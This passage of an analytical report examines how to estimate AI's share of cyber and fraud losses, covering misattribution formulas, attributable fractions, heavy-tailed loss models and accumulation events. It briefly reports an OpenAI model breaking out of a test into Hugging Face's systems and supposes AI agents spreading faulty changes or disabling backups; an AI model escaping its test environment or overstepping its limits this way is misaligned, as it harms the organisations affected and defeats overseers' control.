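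Resilience's claims system would also make AI's contribution difficult to find. It sorts each loss by whether a person, the technology, a supplier, or the company's own rules and controls failed, and none of these categories identifies AI. Only 3.4% of the claims have produced a loss so far, about 1.6 for every 100 policies, and the claims are still developing.

In one of its cases, an attack used AI but left no loss. The finance chief of a small financial firm joined an audio-only meeting in which cloned voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition. The fake chief executive told him to wire the money, and he did. Resilience contacted the banks immediately and recovered the full amount.

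The security firm DomainTools reports that Verizon's 2025 annual breach report found the share of malicious emails containing AI-written text had risen from around 5% to 10% in two years. This is a share of emails sent, most of which presumably fail. For the 2026 edition, Verizon worked with Anthropic to examine 793 malicious actors whom Anthropic had caught using its AI model Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. According to the security blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), the typical actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example in existing malware. Verizon concludes that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

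The median technique had 55 known examples, which suggests that attackers could often have managed without AI. But not every attacker can use a known technique. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A novice may have needed AI for an attack that an expert could have carried out without it.

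These actors can't be used to estimate AI's share of losses, because all of them used AI and the data don't show what their victims lost. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a longer analysis of 832 banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify it. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise and that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

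A news story has also mistaken a Verizon figure for AI's share of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that 31% of breaches start with attackers exploiting a software flaw "in an AI world". Devdiscourse then published *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. The 31% includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI.

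### Why the answers can all be true

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frauds, criminals used AI in 250. Sixty victims noticed and mentioned it, and in all 250 cases the criminals could probably have succeeded without it. The share attributed to AI would be 25% counting all frauds that used it, 6% counting only those whose victims mentioned it, and zero counting only those that required it.

The real figures come from different groups as well. IBM's cover organisations with data breaches, the FBI's mostly cover individuals who lost savings, and Resilience's cover insured companies with average revenue of about $2 billion. The voice-clone fraud would be missing from IBM's survey unless the criminals had also stolen data. The FBI would count it only if the company filed a complaint, and would label it as AI-related only if the complaint mentioned the cloned voices. Anthropic would know about it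 only if the criminals had also used Claude.

The four figures may still be inaccurate. IBM's could be far too high and the FBI's far too low without either contradicting the other. But because the figures rest on different definitions, averaging them would be meaningless, and an analyst who uses one also adopts its definition.

### Correcting for mislabelled cases

Even with a fixed definition, people make mistakes. They miss some attacks that used AI and suspect AI in others that didn't. If π is the true share of cases involving AI, s the share of those cases that people recognise, and f the share of other cases that they wrongly label as AI, the share in the record is

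q = πs + (1 − π)f.

Suppose AI plays a part in 5% of frauds, victims recognise it 60% of the time, and they wrongly blame AI in 10% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 frauds, 50 involve AI, and victims attribute 30 of those to AI. They also attribute 95 of the other 950 to AI. The record therefore contains 125 AI frauds, or 12.5% of the total, although the true share is 5%. About three-quarters of those 125 attributions are wrong, because frauds without AI are so much more common that a 10% error rate among them produces more false attributions than correct ones.

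Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

With q = 12.5%, s = 60% and f = 10%, this gives 5% again. The result depends heavily on f. The same record would imply a true share of 1% if victims wrongly blamed AI in 12% of cases, and almost 14% if they did so in 5% of cases.

The FBI's figures show how wide the range can be. If one in ten victims of AI-assisted investment fraud mentioned AI, and 1% of other victims did, the recorded 6% would mean that fraudsters used AI in 55% of cases. If six in ten mentioned it, and 5% of the others did, the true share would be less than 2%. SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints "a floor, not a ceiling". For money lost to AI-assisted fraud, that is true only if the losses victims didn't report or didn't connect with AI exceed those they wrongly connected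 with it. They may well, but nobody has measured either amount.

Scaling up for unreported fraud does not correct for losses wrongly attributed to AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. This is about seven times the FBI's $893 million, the same ratio as for all online crime, so any wrongly attributed losses in the FBI's total have been scaled up sevenfold too.

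Changes in labelling can also create a trend. Suppose AI played a part in 20% of malicious breaches in both of IBM's last two editions. If organisations recognised 60% of these cases in the first year and 80% in the second, and wrongly attributed 5% and then 11% of the other malicious breaches to AI, the recorded share would rise from 16% to 25%, which is the whole increase IBM reported. Companies have heard a lot about deepfakes since 2025, so some change of this kind is likely, though AI use has probably grown as well.

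To estimate s and f, an analyst needs cases where it is known whether AI was used. For s, the analyst could use computers seized from scam centres to identify victims whom criminals had targeted with AI, then check how many of their complaints mention it. For f, the analyst could apply the current labelling rule to complaints from 2015, when fraudsters had no access to modern language models or voice cloning, so nearly every AI label would be false. The resulting estimate of f would probably be too low for today's complaints, because people now think about AI more and fraudsters advertise fake AI investments.

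As with complaint rates, a correction in dollars needs separate values of s and f for small and large losses. The average loss was $145,000 in AI-related investment complaints and $117,000 in other investment complaints. AI may help fraudsters take more, or people who have lost more may write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI.

### From AI use to AI's share of losses

Even a corrected share measures only how often criminals used AI. To estimate how many frauds happened because of AI, analysts can use the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many lung cancer cases are due to smoking, since some smokers would have developed the disease anyway.

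Suppose criminals used AI in 60 out of every 100 successful frauds, and AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by a factor of 1.3. Without AI, the attempts behind those 60 frauds would have succeeded 60 / 1.3 ≈ 46 times. AI therefore accounts for about 14 of the 100 frauds. In general, if p is the share of successful frauds that used AI and k is the factor by which AI multiplied them,

attributable fraction = p × (1 − 1/k).

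Multiplying 60% by the 30% improvement would give 18%, which is too high because the 30% applies to the smaller number of frauds that would have succeeded without AI. The share p must also be measured among successful frauds, not attempts. In this example, AI was used in only about 54% of attempts, and putting that number into the formula would give 12%.

AI may also let criminals make more attempts. If it doubled the number of AI-assisted attempts and multiplied their success rate by 1.3, k would be 2.6.

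| Effect of AI on the frauds that used it | k | Share of all frauds due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0% |
| Success rate × 1.3 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Success rate × 2 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Attempts × 2 and success rate × 1.3 | 2.6 | 37% |

Every row has the same 60% share of use, so evidence about use alone can only set an upper limit. For losses in dollars, p becomes the share of money lost in frauds that used AI, and k also includes any increase in the loss per fraud.

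When k is 1.3, each fraud that used AI has about a 23% chance of having needed it. Someone who asks whether each of the 60 frauds would probably have happened anyway will answer yes every time and attribute none to AI, even though about 14 wouldn't have happened without it. The editors of the AI Incident Database apply a similar test of probability to each event, and Resilience's remark that its losses didn't need AI may rest on the same kind of judgement. This rule attributes no frauds to AI until k exceeds 2, and then it attributes all 60.

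Measuring k is the hard part. Companies already test their employees with fake phishing messages, and jcmunera reports that in Verizon's data the typical click rate was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email. A company could compare AI-written and human-written messages in the same way, sending each to employees chosen at random. This would give a factor for clicks, but a click is only one step towards a loss. Real criminals also choose when to use AI. If the better-organised gangs adopt it first, a simple comparison of frauds with and without AI will overstate its effect, because those gangs' frauds would succeed more often anyway.

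A victim who loses all his savings to an AI-assisted scam can't lose them again to an ordinary one. If some of these victims would otherwise have fallen for another scam within months, removing AI would prevent fewer losses than the formula suggests.

### Testing IBM's $6 million

IBM puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, and says AI-driven attacks add $1 million per breach. Comparing these averages can't show that AI caused the difference. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* misreports the $6 million figure as the average for all breaches.

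The comparison group is a problem because it includes the AI-enabled breaches themselves. If they were a quarter of all breaches, the others averaged about $4.65 million, and the gap was $1.35 million. But the others also include accidents, which may cost less than attacks. If half of all breaches were accidents averaging $4.2 million, and AI-enabled attacks were a quarter of the malicious breaches, then malicious breaches without AI averaged $5.7 million and the gap was only $0.3 million. The comparison should use the average for malicious breaches without AI, which IBM's announcement does not give.

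Attackers may also use AI against targets where breaches cost more. IBM found that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, especially financial services and energy. The average breach in financial services cost $6.29 million, more than the average AI-enabled breach. If half of the AI-enabled breaches were at financial firms and the rest cost the global average, the mix of industries alone would raise the average to $5.64 million, nearly two-thirds of the way from the global average to $6 million.

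Company size could matter even more, since criminals have good reason to save elaborate deepfakes for rich companies. NetDiligence's averages for large and smaller companies differ by about $10 million, so the average breach in a group would cost about $1 million more if the group's share of large companies were 10 percentage points higher.

Another possible explanation is how long breaches last. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Adjusting for duration makes sense if AI-enabled attacks last longer only because they hit companies with complicated networks. But if AI helps attackers stay hidden, the longer duration is part of the harm AI does, and adjusting for it would hide that effect.

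The cost gap can also arise because a company that pays for a long investigation is more likely to discover that the attackers used AI, and the investigation counts towards the cost of the breach. Cheap breaches that used AI would then tend to be misclassified as breaches without it.

The gap could also be due to chance. A quarter of 602 breaches is about 150. If the standard deviation of costs were as large as the mean, the gap in average cost between those 150 and the rest would have a standard error of about $0.5 million. If it were twice the mean, the standard error would be about $0.9 million.

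A fairer test would compare AI-enabled attacks with other malicious breaches at companies of similar size in the same industry and country. Until somebody publishes one, the $1 million is best treated as only a difference between two groups. Even if AI caused all of it, the loss to attribute to AI would be far smaller than the total cost of AI-enabled breaches. If a quarter of all breaches were AI-enabled and cost $6 million each, they would account for 30% of total costs, but the extra $1 million in each would account for only 5%.

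### Recording a probability and an evidence grade

Most of these problems get worse when a record has only a yes-or-no field for AI. A blank may mean that investigators ruled AI out or that nobody looked. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) acknowledges that incident details are often missing, even though almost a hundred organisations contribute data. Recording a probability that AI was involved would preserve this uncertainty, and an evidence grade would show what the probability is based on.

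Mengesha and colleagues grade their estimates of total harm in a similar way, following practice in climate science and medicine, and let the least certain ingredient set the grade for the whole result. For single events, an analyst could use four grades:

- **A:** direct evidence, such as a developer's logs or a seized computer.
- **B:** a specialist's analysis of a recording, a message or malicious code.
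- **C:** the belief of a victim or journalist.
- **D:** nothing except the type of attack.

The probabilities for the weaker grades come from the mislabelling example. If 5% of frauds involve AI and the labels have the error rates in that example, a fraud with an AI label has a 24% chance of involving AI, and one without a label has a 2% chance. The table applies these figures to four invented losses.

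| Event | Loss | Grade | Probability of AI use | Expected loss involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, with the attacker's AI conversations recovered | $1 million | A | 100% | $1 million |
| Payment ordered by a voice that a specialist judges to be cloned | $2 million | B | 90% | $1.8 million |
| Investment fraud in which the victim mentions AI | $500,000 | C | 24% | $120,000 |
| Payment fraud with no mention of AI | $10 million | D | 2% | $200,000 |
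| Total | $13.5 million | | | $3.12 million |

Recording AI involvement as yes or no would give a total loss of $3.5 million, all from the first three events. The two totals are close here, but the analyst needs the probabilities to see which judgments could change the estimate most. If the chance of AI in the $10 million fraud were 20% instead of 2%, the expected loss would rise by $1.8 million, more than half its current value. The analyst should therefore report the total with and without grade D events.

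The $3.12 million still counts losses where AI was used, whether or not AI increased them. If AI multiplied losses by a factor k of 1.3 in each type of attack, about $720,000 of the total would be due to AI. It makes sense to keep this step separate because evidence about k comes from experiments and comparisons between groups, and seldom from the file on a single loss. Analysts can then apply a better estimate of k to old events without reopening them.

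Each entry should also record AI's role, who made the judgement, the date of the loss and, where possible, the model involved. Without the model's name or at least the date, analysts can't match the loss to a level of AI capability. They should also check their probabilities against later evidence from trials or developers. Among the cases this evidence settles, about three in ten of those given a 30% probability of AI involvement should turn out to have involved AI. The settled cases won't be typical, since police and developers investigate some crimes much more than others, but a large discrepancy would show that the probabilities need revising.

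## Estimating severe losses from few events

A few very large losses can account for most of the money in a record. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) lists 668 losses at information companies from the Advisen database, with a median of $38,000 and a mean of $12 million. One $5 billion loss makes up 62% of the total, and without it the mean would be $4.6 million. An analyst who needs the mean severity for a damage function therefore has to estimate how often such losses happen, usually from a few examples.

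### Lognormal and Pareto tails

The tail of a loss distribution contains the largest losses. Analysts usually describe it with a lognormal or a Pareto curve. Both curves can fit the same records about equally well but give very different estimates for losses larger than those recorded.

If the logarithm of a lognormal loss X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that the loss exceeds x is

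P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The median is e<sup>μ</sup> and the mean is e<sup>μ + σ²/2</sup>, which is always finite.

A Pareto distribution starts at a threshold u. For losses above it,

P(X > x) = (x / u)<sup>−α</sup>,

where α is the tail index. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare. If α is 1, it is ten times as rare, and if α is 0.5, only about three times.

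The mean of a Pareto distribution is αu / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. When α = 1, for example, losses of $10–100 million are ten times as large as losses of $1–10 million but one-tenth as likely, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the sum has no limit. When α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

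If a loss model has an infinite mean, average losses may not stabilize as the record grows, even though no real loss is infinite. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* with three standard distributions. The average of 100 independent draws from a bell curve varies a tenth as much as a single draw. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1, the average varies as much as a single draw, and with a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, it varies 100 times as much. Pal and colleagues conclude that an insurer covering many such risks can end up worse off than if it covered few, even when the risks are independent.

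### A worked example from Verizon's percentiles

In Verizon's study of insurance claims, half of the recorded losses exceed $83,000, a tenth exceed $920,000 and one in 40 exceeds $5 million. A lognormal distribution fitted to the first two figures has σ = ln(920,000 / 83,000) / 1.28 ≈ 1.88, where 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds a tenth of the time. The corresponding value for one in 40 is 1.96, so under this distribution one in 40 losses would exceed $83,000 × e<sup>1.96 × 1.88</sup>, or about $3.3 million, which is about a third less than the reported $5 million.

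A Pareto curve through the top two points has a tail index of

α = ln(10% / 2.5%) / ln($5 million / $920,000) ≈ 0.82.

This is below 1, so the theoretical mean is infinite. The table extends both curves to rarer losses.

| Share of losses that are larger | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $920,000 | $920,000 |
| 2.5% | $3.3 million | $5 million |
| 0.1% | $27 million | $250 million |
| 0.01% | $89 million | $4.2 billion |

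The lognormal's tail is too thin. Its mean would be about $480,000, less than half of Verizon's seven-figure mean. The Pareto curve remains untested, because its slope was set using both available percentiles. The one-in-10,000 loss of $4.2 billion is extrapolated from losses hundreds of times smaller.

The mean also depends on the largest loss the analyst considers possible. If losses above $1 million follow a Pareto curve with α = 0.82, truncated at a maximum, their mean is about $6 million for a maximum of $100 million, $11 million for $1 billion and $19 million for $10 billion. Even with no maximum, only about one in 44 of these losses would exceed $100 million, so a small file might contain none that large and be no help in choosing the maximum.

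### Peaks over threshold

Analysts rarely need one curve for all losses. The peaks-over-threshold method fits only the large ones, in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Count the share of losses above it, P(X > u).
3. Subtract u from each of those losses.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the remainders.

The chance of a loss above x is then

P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + (x − u) / s)<sup>−α</sup>,

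where s sets the scale. When s equals u, the last factor is the simple Pareto formula. The method has a theorem behind it: for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this shape, whatever the smaller losses look like.

The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. Ordinary losses can distort the estimate if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far leaves too few losses to fit. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) calls the choice an open problem with no universally accepted method, and proposes averaging over several thresholds because this may reduce the effect of one bad choice.

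The Hill estimator is a common way to estimate the tail index α. The analyst divides each of the k losses above the threshold by the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate of α is 1 divided by that average, and its standard error is roughly α / √k.

Suppose an insurer has 20 AI-related losses above $5 million and estimates a tail index of 0.82. The standard error is 0.82 / √20 ≈ 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.18. The mean of losses above $5 million would be about $33 million at the upper end of this interval and infinite at the lower end, so these 20 losses are too few to determine whether the mean is finite.

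Ruling out an index of 1 would take about 80 such losses. If one AI claim in 40 exceeded $5 million, as in Verizon's data, the insurer would need about 3,200 AI claims. Verizon's data include about 620 losses above $5 million, and an index of 0.82 estimated from all of them would have an interval of only 0.75 to 0.88. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for cyber claims as a whole. The interval assumes that the tail is Pareto, the losses are independent and the amounts are complete. Policy limits already violate the last assumption, and they make the tail look thinner than it is.

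### Whether cyber losses have a finite mean

Malavasi and colleagues applied the Hill estimator to their Advisen losses, separately for each type of event and each industry. Most estimates of the tail index were below 0.5. They conclude that cyber losses generally have no finite mean, which could put their insurability in doubt.

Advisen's bias towards large losses could produce much of this result, because it makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose a loss 100 times as large is 30 times as likely to appear with a dollar figure. Over that range, a true tail index of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would be estimated as about 0.46.

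Malavasi and colleagues also fitted generalised Pareto curves, using the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the shape. Eight of the 14 event types ended up with no threshold, so the "tail" included every loss. For malicious data breaches it included 619 of 719 losses, starting at $26,300. Some event types had only a few dozen losses, and the test rarely rejects a shape with so little data. These fits therefore describe the whole range of losses more than the extreme ones.

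Peters and colleagues, several of whom were also on that team, reanalyzed the same database to see how much the results depended on the method. Statisticians have proposed more than 100 estimators of the tail index. The ones Peters and colleagues tried gave widely different values, as did versions that trim the largest losses. They trimmed these losses because some of the largest reported sums may never have become actual losses. Depending on these choices, the calculated price of insurance ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was uninsurable.

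*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the mean, reporting that the expected loss is finite. The researchers analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of towns, from a database of more than 200,000 records. They developed an algorithm that finds the threshold automatically.

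Both results could be right for their own data. The Gendarmerie's area covers 95% of French territory but only 55% of the population. Its complaints come from individuals and companies in that area, which probably has few head offices of the largest companies, and a small business can't lose $5 billion. An analyst who uses a tail index from either study is assuming a mix of victims similar to that study's.

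### Whether the tail is growing

A damage function for AI would have to account for whether severe losses are becoming more severe. Researchers have disagreed about this for data breaches since 2016, when Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found that the tail was getting heavier, and Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued that it wasn't.

In 2019, Wheatley and colleagues revisited the question using 1,713 US breaches from January 2005 to September 2017, each involving more than 10,000 personal records. Separating the breaches by cause partly resolved the dispute. Breaches by outside hackers grew larger, while those from accidental disclosures, insider thefts and lost hardware stayed roughly the same size. The frequency of hacks rose by 8% a year for those that exposed more than 10,000 records and by 19% a year for those that exposed more than a million.

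They also estimated the tail index for hacks over a moving window of 50 events. It fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. With 50 events, the standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.05, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not adjust for the amount of data that companies held, so the drop may reflect more capable hackers or larger databases.

Wheatley and colleagues fitted three distributions to the sizes of hacks since 2014. A plain Pareto fitted significantly worse than the other two because the largest breaches were smaller than it implied. A Pareto truncated at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack so far, was statistically indistinguishable from a lognormal. Truncation makes sense for breaches because nobody can steal more records than a database contains. That maximum can rise as databases grow, so they set it at 10 billion records for their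 forecast.

That forecast shows how wide an honest range can be. For the second half of 2018, they predicted a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the US, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They report an actual total so far of about 4.5 billion and call it close to the median, but that is nine times the median and not far below their 90th percentile of 5.4 billion. They may have meant 0.45 billion. Both figures are compatible with the forecast, because it is so broad that half a year of data could hardly contradict it.

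These indices are for numbers of records, and converting them to dollars can change whether the mean is finite. If cost rises with the number of records to the power b, the tail index in dollars is α / b. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of 0.76 for b, from moderate breaches, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. With α = 0.35, the first estimate gives an index in dollars of 0.46, which implies an infinite mean, and the second gives 1.17, which implies a finite one.

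Dollar losses give no clearer evidence of a trend. Malavasi and colleagues write that severity rose over time for malicious breaches, phishing and extortion. In their estimates, the scale s rose for these events, but the tail index also rose, which means a thinner tail. The two parameters are hard to separate because raising both can leave the fit to most of the losses almost unchanged.

A Pareto curve through the top 10% and top 2.5% points in Verizon's yearly percentiles has an index of 0.80 for 2019 and 0.87 for 2024. The two years have 7,348 claims in total, and if these are split about evenly, the difference could easily be due to chance. Large losses roughly doubled, but typical losses nearly doubled too, so these percentiles show no sign that the tail became heavier. Late lawsuits over 2024 incidents could still change that.

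### Mixing small and large companies

Pooling claims from different kinds of companies can produce a heavy tail. Lognormal curves fitted to Verizon's median and 97.5th percentile for each size group imply that about one claim in 600 exceeds $5 million at companies with revenue under $25 million, compared with one in ten at companies with revenue above $250 million.

A mixture of three small-company claims for every large-company claim, with the companies in between left out, has 9.6% of losses above $920,000 and 2.6% above $5 million, almost exactly as in Verizon's full data. A Pareto curve through these two points would have a tail index of 0.77 and an infinite mean. But both parts of the mixture are lognormal, and its mean is about $950,000.

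The two descriptions differ more in the far tail. The mixture gives a one-in-10,000 loss of about $490 million, compared with $4.2 billion for the Pareto curve in the table above. The mixture is also flawed, because its median is too low and its mean still falls short of $1 million, but it fits the top percentiles about as well as a curve with no finite mean.

Fitting each size group separately avoids the problem but leaves fewer large losses in each group. Splitting 20 exceedances into two groups of 10 would raise each group's standard error by about 40%.

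### Thousands of claims from one event

The formulas so far treat each loss as a separate piece of evidence. An accumulation event breaks this assumption, because one failure causes losses at many organisations at once. If a faulty update at a software supplier leads to 5,000 claims, an insurer learns a great deal about what such an outage costs each customer, but has only one event from which to estimate how often suppliers fail on that scale.

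One event in five years is very weak evidence of a rate. The usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from once in 200 years to slightly more than once a year. An analyst who entered the 5,000 claims as independent losses would get an interval that is far too narrow.

Verizon's data has this problem for claims involving failures and malware in widely used software. The study charts 600 such claims, with a median loss of $253,000. The top 2.5% is about 15 claims, with losses above $100 million that Verizon describes as policy caps. The anonymous file does not identify the event behind each claim, so these 15 could come from 15 supplier failures or only two.

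Vendor incidents caused 81.5% of incurred losses at the insurer Resilience in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% in the first half of 2026. Their share of claims fell less, from 61.3% to 31.8%. In 2024, attacks on two suppliers, Change Healthcare and CDK Global, interrupted many clients' business for weeks and led to individual claims of more than $10 million. Resilience attributes the fall in losses to the absence of a widespread event and says exposure did not drop, but a curve fitted to these two periods would show vendor risk almost disappearing.

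The missing vendor losses also distort the other categories, since the shares must add up to 100%. Social engineering rose from 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% in the first half of 2026. Over that period, total losses per 100 policies, calculated by multiplying claim frequency, the share of claims with a loss and average severity, fell from about $2.6 million to $730,000. Social engineering losses therefore rose by about a third, from about $470,000 to $630,000 per 100 policies, while their share grew almost fivefold. The latest claims are still developing, so the increase may turn out larger.

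### A tail index for accumulation events

There are too few catastrophic cyber events to fit a loss distribution to them directly. A catalogue by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 24 over about 30 years, each with an economic loss of at least $800 million, and only six are from the last decade. To enlarge the sample, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, added multi-victim events with losses below $1 billion, which they call "kittens". They assume that kittens and catastrophes follow the same distribution.

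One study used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by common cause, based on their descriptions, which reduced over 5,000 claims to more than 150 events. A manual check of 600 labelled claims found four mistakes. The study measured each event by its number of victims because insured losses are capped and many claims were still open. It weighted these counts for the number of claims available each year. The four known catastrophes of the period all ranked among the top ten events, although CDK Global came only seventh.

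Henderson and colleagues' best-fitting power law has a density exponent of 1.74, so its tail index is 0.74 and its mean is infinite. A reader who took 1.74 for the tail index would wrongly conclude that the mean is finite. Under this fit, events with at least ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better, but neither difference was significant, and Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

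They used 10,000 resampled versions of the data to estimate how often larger events would occur. The table is based on their assumptions that the largest event in their data, the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, cost $2 billion, and that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Average return period | Loss divided by return period |
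|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion a year |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion a year |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion a year |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion a year |

The last column keeps rising, as it does for any tail index below 1. The rarest events in the table contribute most to the expected loss, and they are also furthest from the data.

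Henderson and colleagues find the 206-year estimate reassuring because, by comparison, five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion in the last 20 years. But its standard deviation is 621 years, three times the estimate. Averaging return periods also makes disasters look rarer than they are. If half the resampled fits gave 20 years and half gave 392, the average would be 206, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or once in 38 years. Applying the best-fit index of 0.74 to the 4.2-year figure gives about 127 years.

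The historical catalogue fits the model poorly. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the catalogue has nine events in 28 years that were at least ten times as costly, while the model predicts one. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike outage of 2024. The model therefore fits recent years better, but this also means that the hazard changed a great deal within three decades, and a forecast for the next 206 years assumes that it won't change again.

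They also give a reason their worst case may be too pessimistic. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard about the spreading malware switched off their computers before it reached them. Such reactions could thin the extreme end of the loss distribution's tail. But companies need time to react, and an attack or faulty update that reached every customer within minutes would leave them little.

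### What zero events prove

Resilience found no losses attributable to AI in the first half of 2026. Even a record with no losses gives an upper bound on their probability. If p is the yearly chance of an AI-related loss per policy, the chance of seeing none in n independent policy-years is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on p the rule of three.

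Resilience doesn't publish its number of policies. If it had 2,000 policies over half a year, or 1,000 policy-years, the upper bound would be three AI-related losses per 1,000 policies a year.

Incomplete reporting weakens the bound. If the insurer recognises only a share r of AI-related losses, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). With r at 20%, it rises from 3 to 15 per 1,000. Resilience's figures imply about 31 losses of all kinds per 1,000 policies a year, so the insurer could have recorded no AI-related losses even if AI played a part in almost half of them. If the insurer could not recognise any AI-related losses, r would be zero and the record would set no bound.

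The count n also has to match the hazard. For a voice-cloning fraud against one company, each policy is a fairly separate trial. For the failure of an AI system that all the clients use, the 2,000 policies share the same six months of exposure, so n is half a year. The rule then gives an upper bound of six such failures a year, which rules out almost none of the rates that people worry about. Four years without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 0.75 a year, and that assumes the systems in the first year were as dangerous as those in the fourth.

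An upper bound on event frequency does not bound expected loss unless mean severity also has a known limit. At three events per 1,000 policies and Resilience's average severity of $470,000, the expected loss would be $1,410 per policy, and it would rise in proportion to mean severity.

Near misses can add evidence where losses are absent. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, which was hit by the same 2011 tsunami as Fukushima Daiichi but avoided a complete blackout because, by chance, it kept one external power line. An accident record would omit Daini, but nuclear engineers would ask how likely that line was to fail. We could similarly ask how likely a worse outcome was when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody has a tested model of AI failures from which to calculate the answer.

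### Why past losses cannot bound an unprecedented AI event

Extreme value theory can estimate losses larger than any on record, but only if those losses arise in the same way as the recorded ones. Henderson and colleagues accept this limit. They treat big cyber events as "gray swans", whose frequency can be inferred from smaller events, and concede that true black swans are unpredictable.

An AI event could belong to either group. Resilience describes an AI agent making one faulty change that spreads through every production system at once, with no human in the loop to catch it. The CrowdStrike update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, was much the same kind of failure, so past outages are of some use in estimating the loss. They are much less useful for estimating losses from an AI system that adapts to the defenders' response or disables the backups that earlier victims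 relied on.

Suppose a new hazard of this sort has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, which adds $10 billion to the expected annual loss. Ten years of records would still have a 90% chance of containing no such loss, and in that case every fit in this section would be the same as if the hazard did not exist. More claims from those ten years would narrow the interval around the tail index but provide no information about the hazard.

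Analysts have to set a maximum loss using information from outside the loss record. For a data breach, the maximum is the size of the largest database, and for an insurer, it is the sum of its policy limits. To set a maximum for society's losses from an AI failure, an analyst would need to know which systems depend on the same model, how quickly a fault could spread between them and how long people could manage without them.

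## Testing whether losses rise with AI capability

The slope of a damage function is the change in expected loss as AI becomes more capable. Regressing losses on a capability measure over several years gives an estimate, but AI use, reporting and defence have grown along with capability, so the fitted slope may reflect any of them. Dollar losses from social engineering in the insurer Resilience's claims show no steady rise, but five half-years of data are too few to rule out a large effect.

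### The regression and its confounders

The simplest model assumes that each extra point of capability multiplies the expected loss by the same factor. Taking logarithms of the recorded-loss equation then gives a straight line:

log R<sub>t</sub> = α + βc<sub>t</sub> + log E<sub>t</sub> + log a<sub>t</sub> + log r<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

For each period t, R is the recorded loss, c is capability, E is exposure, a is the share attributed to AI, r is the share reported and ε is chance variation. The analyst wants to estimate β, the slope on capability. If β is 0.04, ten more points of capability raise the expected loss by about 49%.

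An analyst who has no figures for exposure, attribution or reporting has to omit them from the regression, so their growth raises the estimated slope of losses on capability, while better defences lower it. If AI raised losses by 43% a year and defenders cut them by 30% a year, recorded losses would be flat, because 1.43 × 0.70 ≈ 1.00. The estimated effect of capability would be about zero even though AI was helping attackers a great deal.

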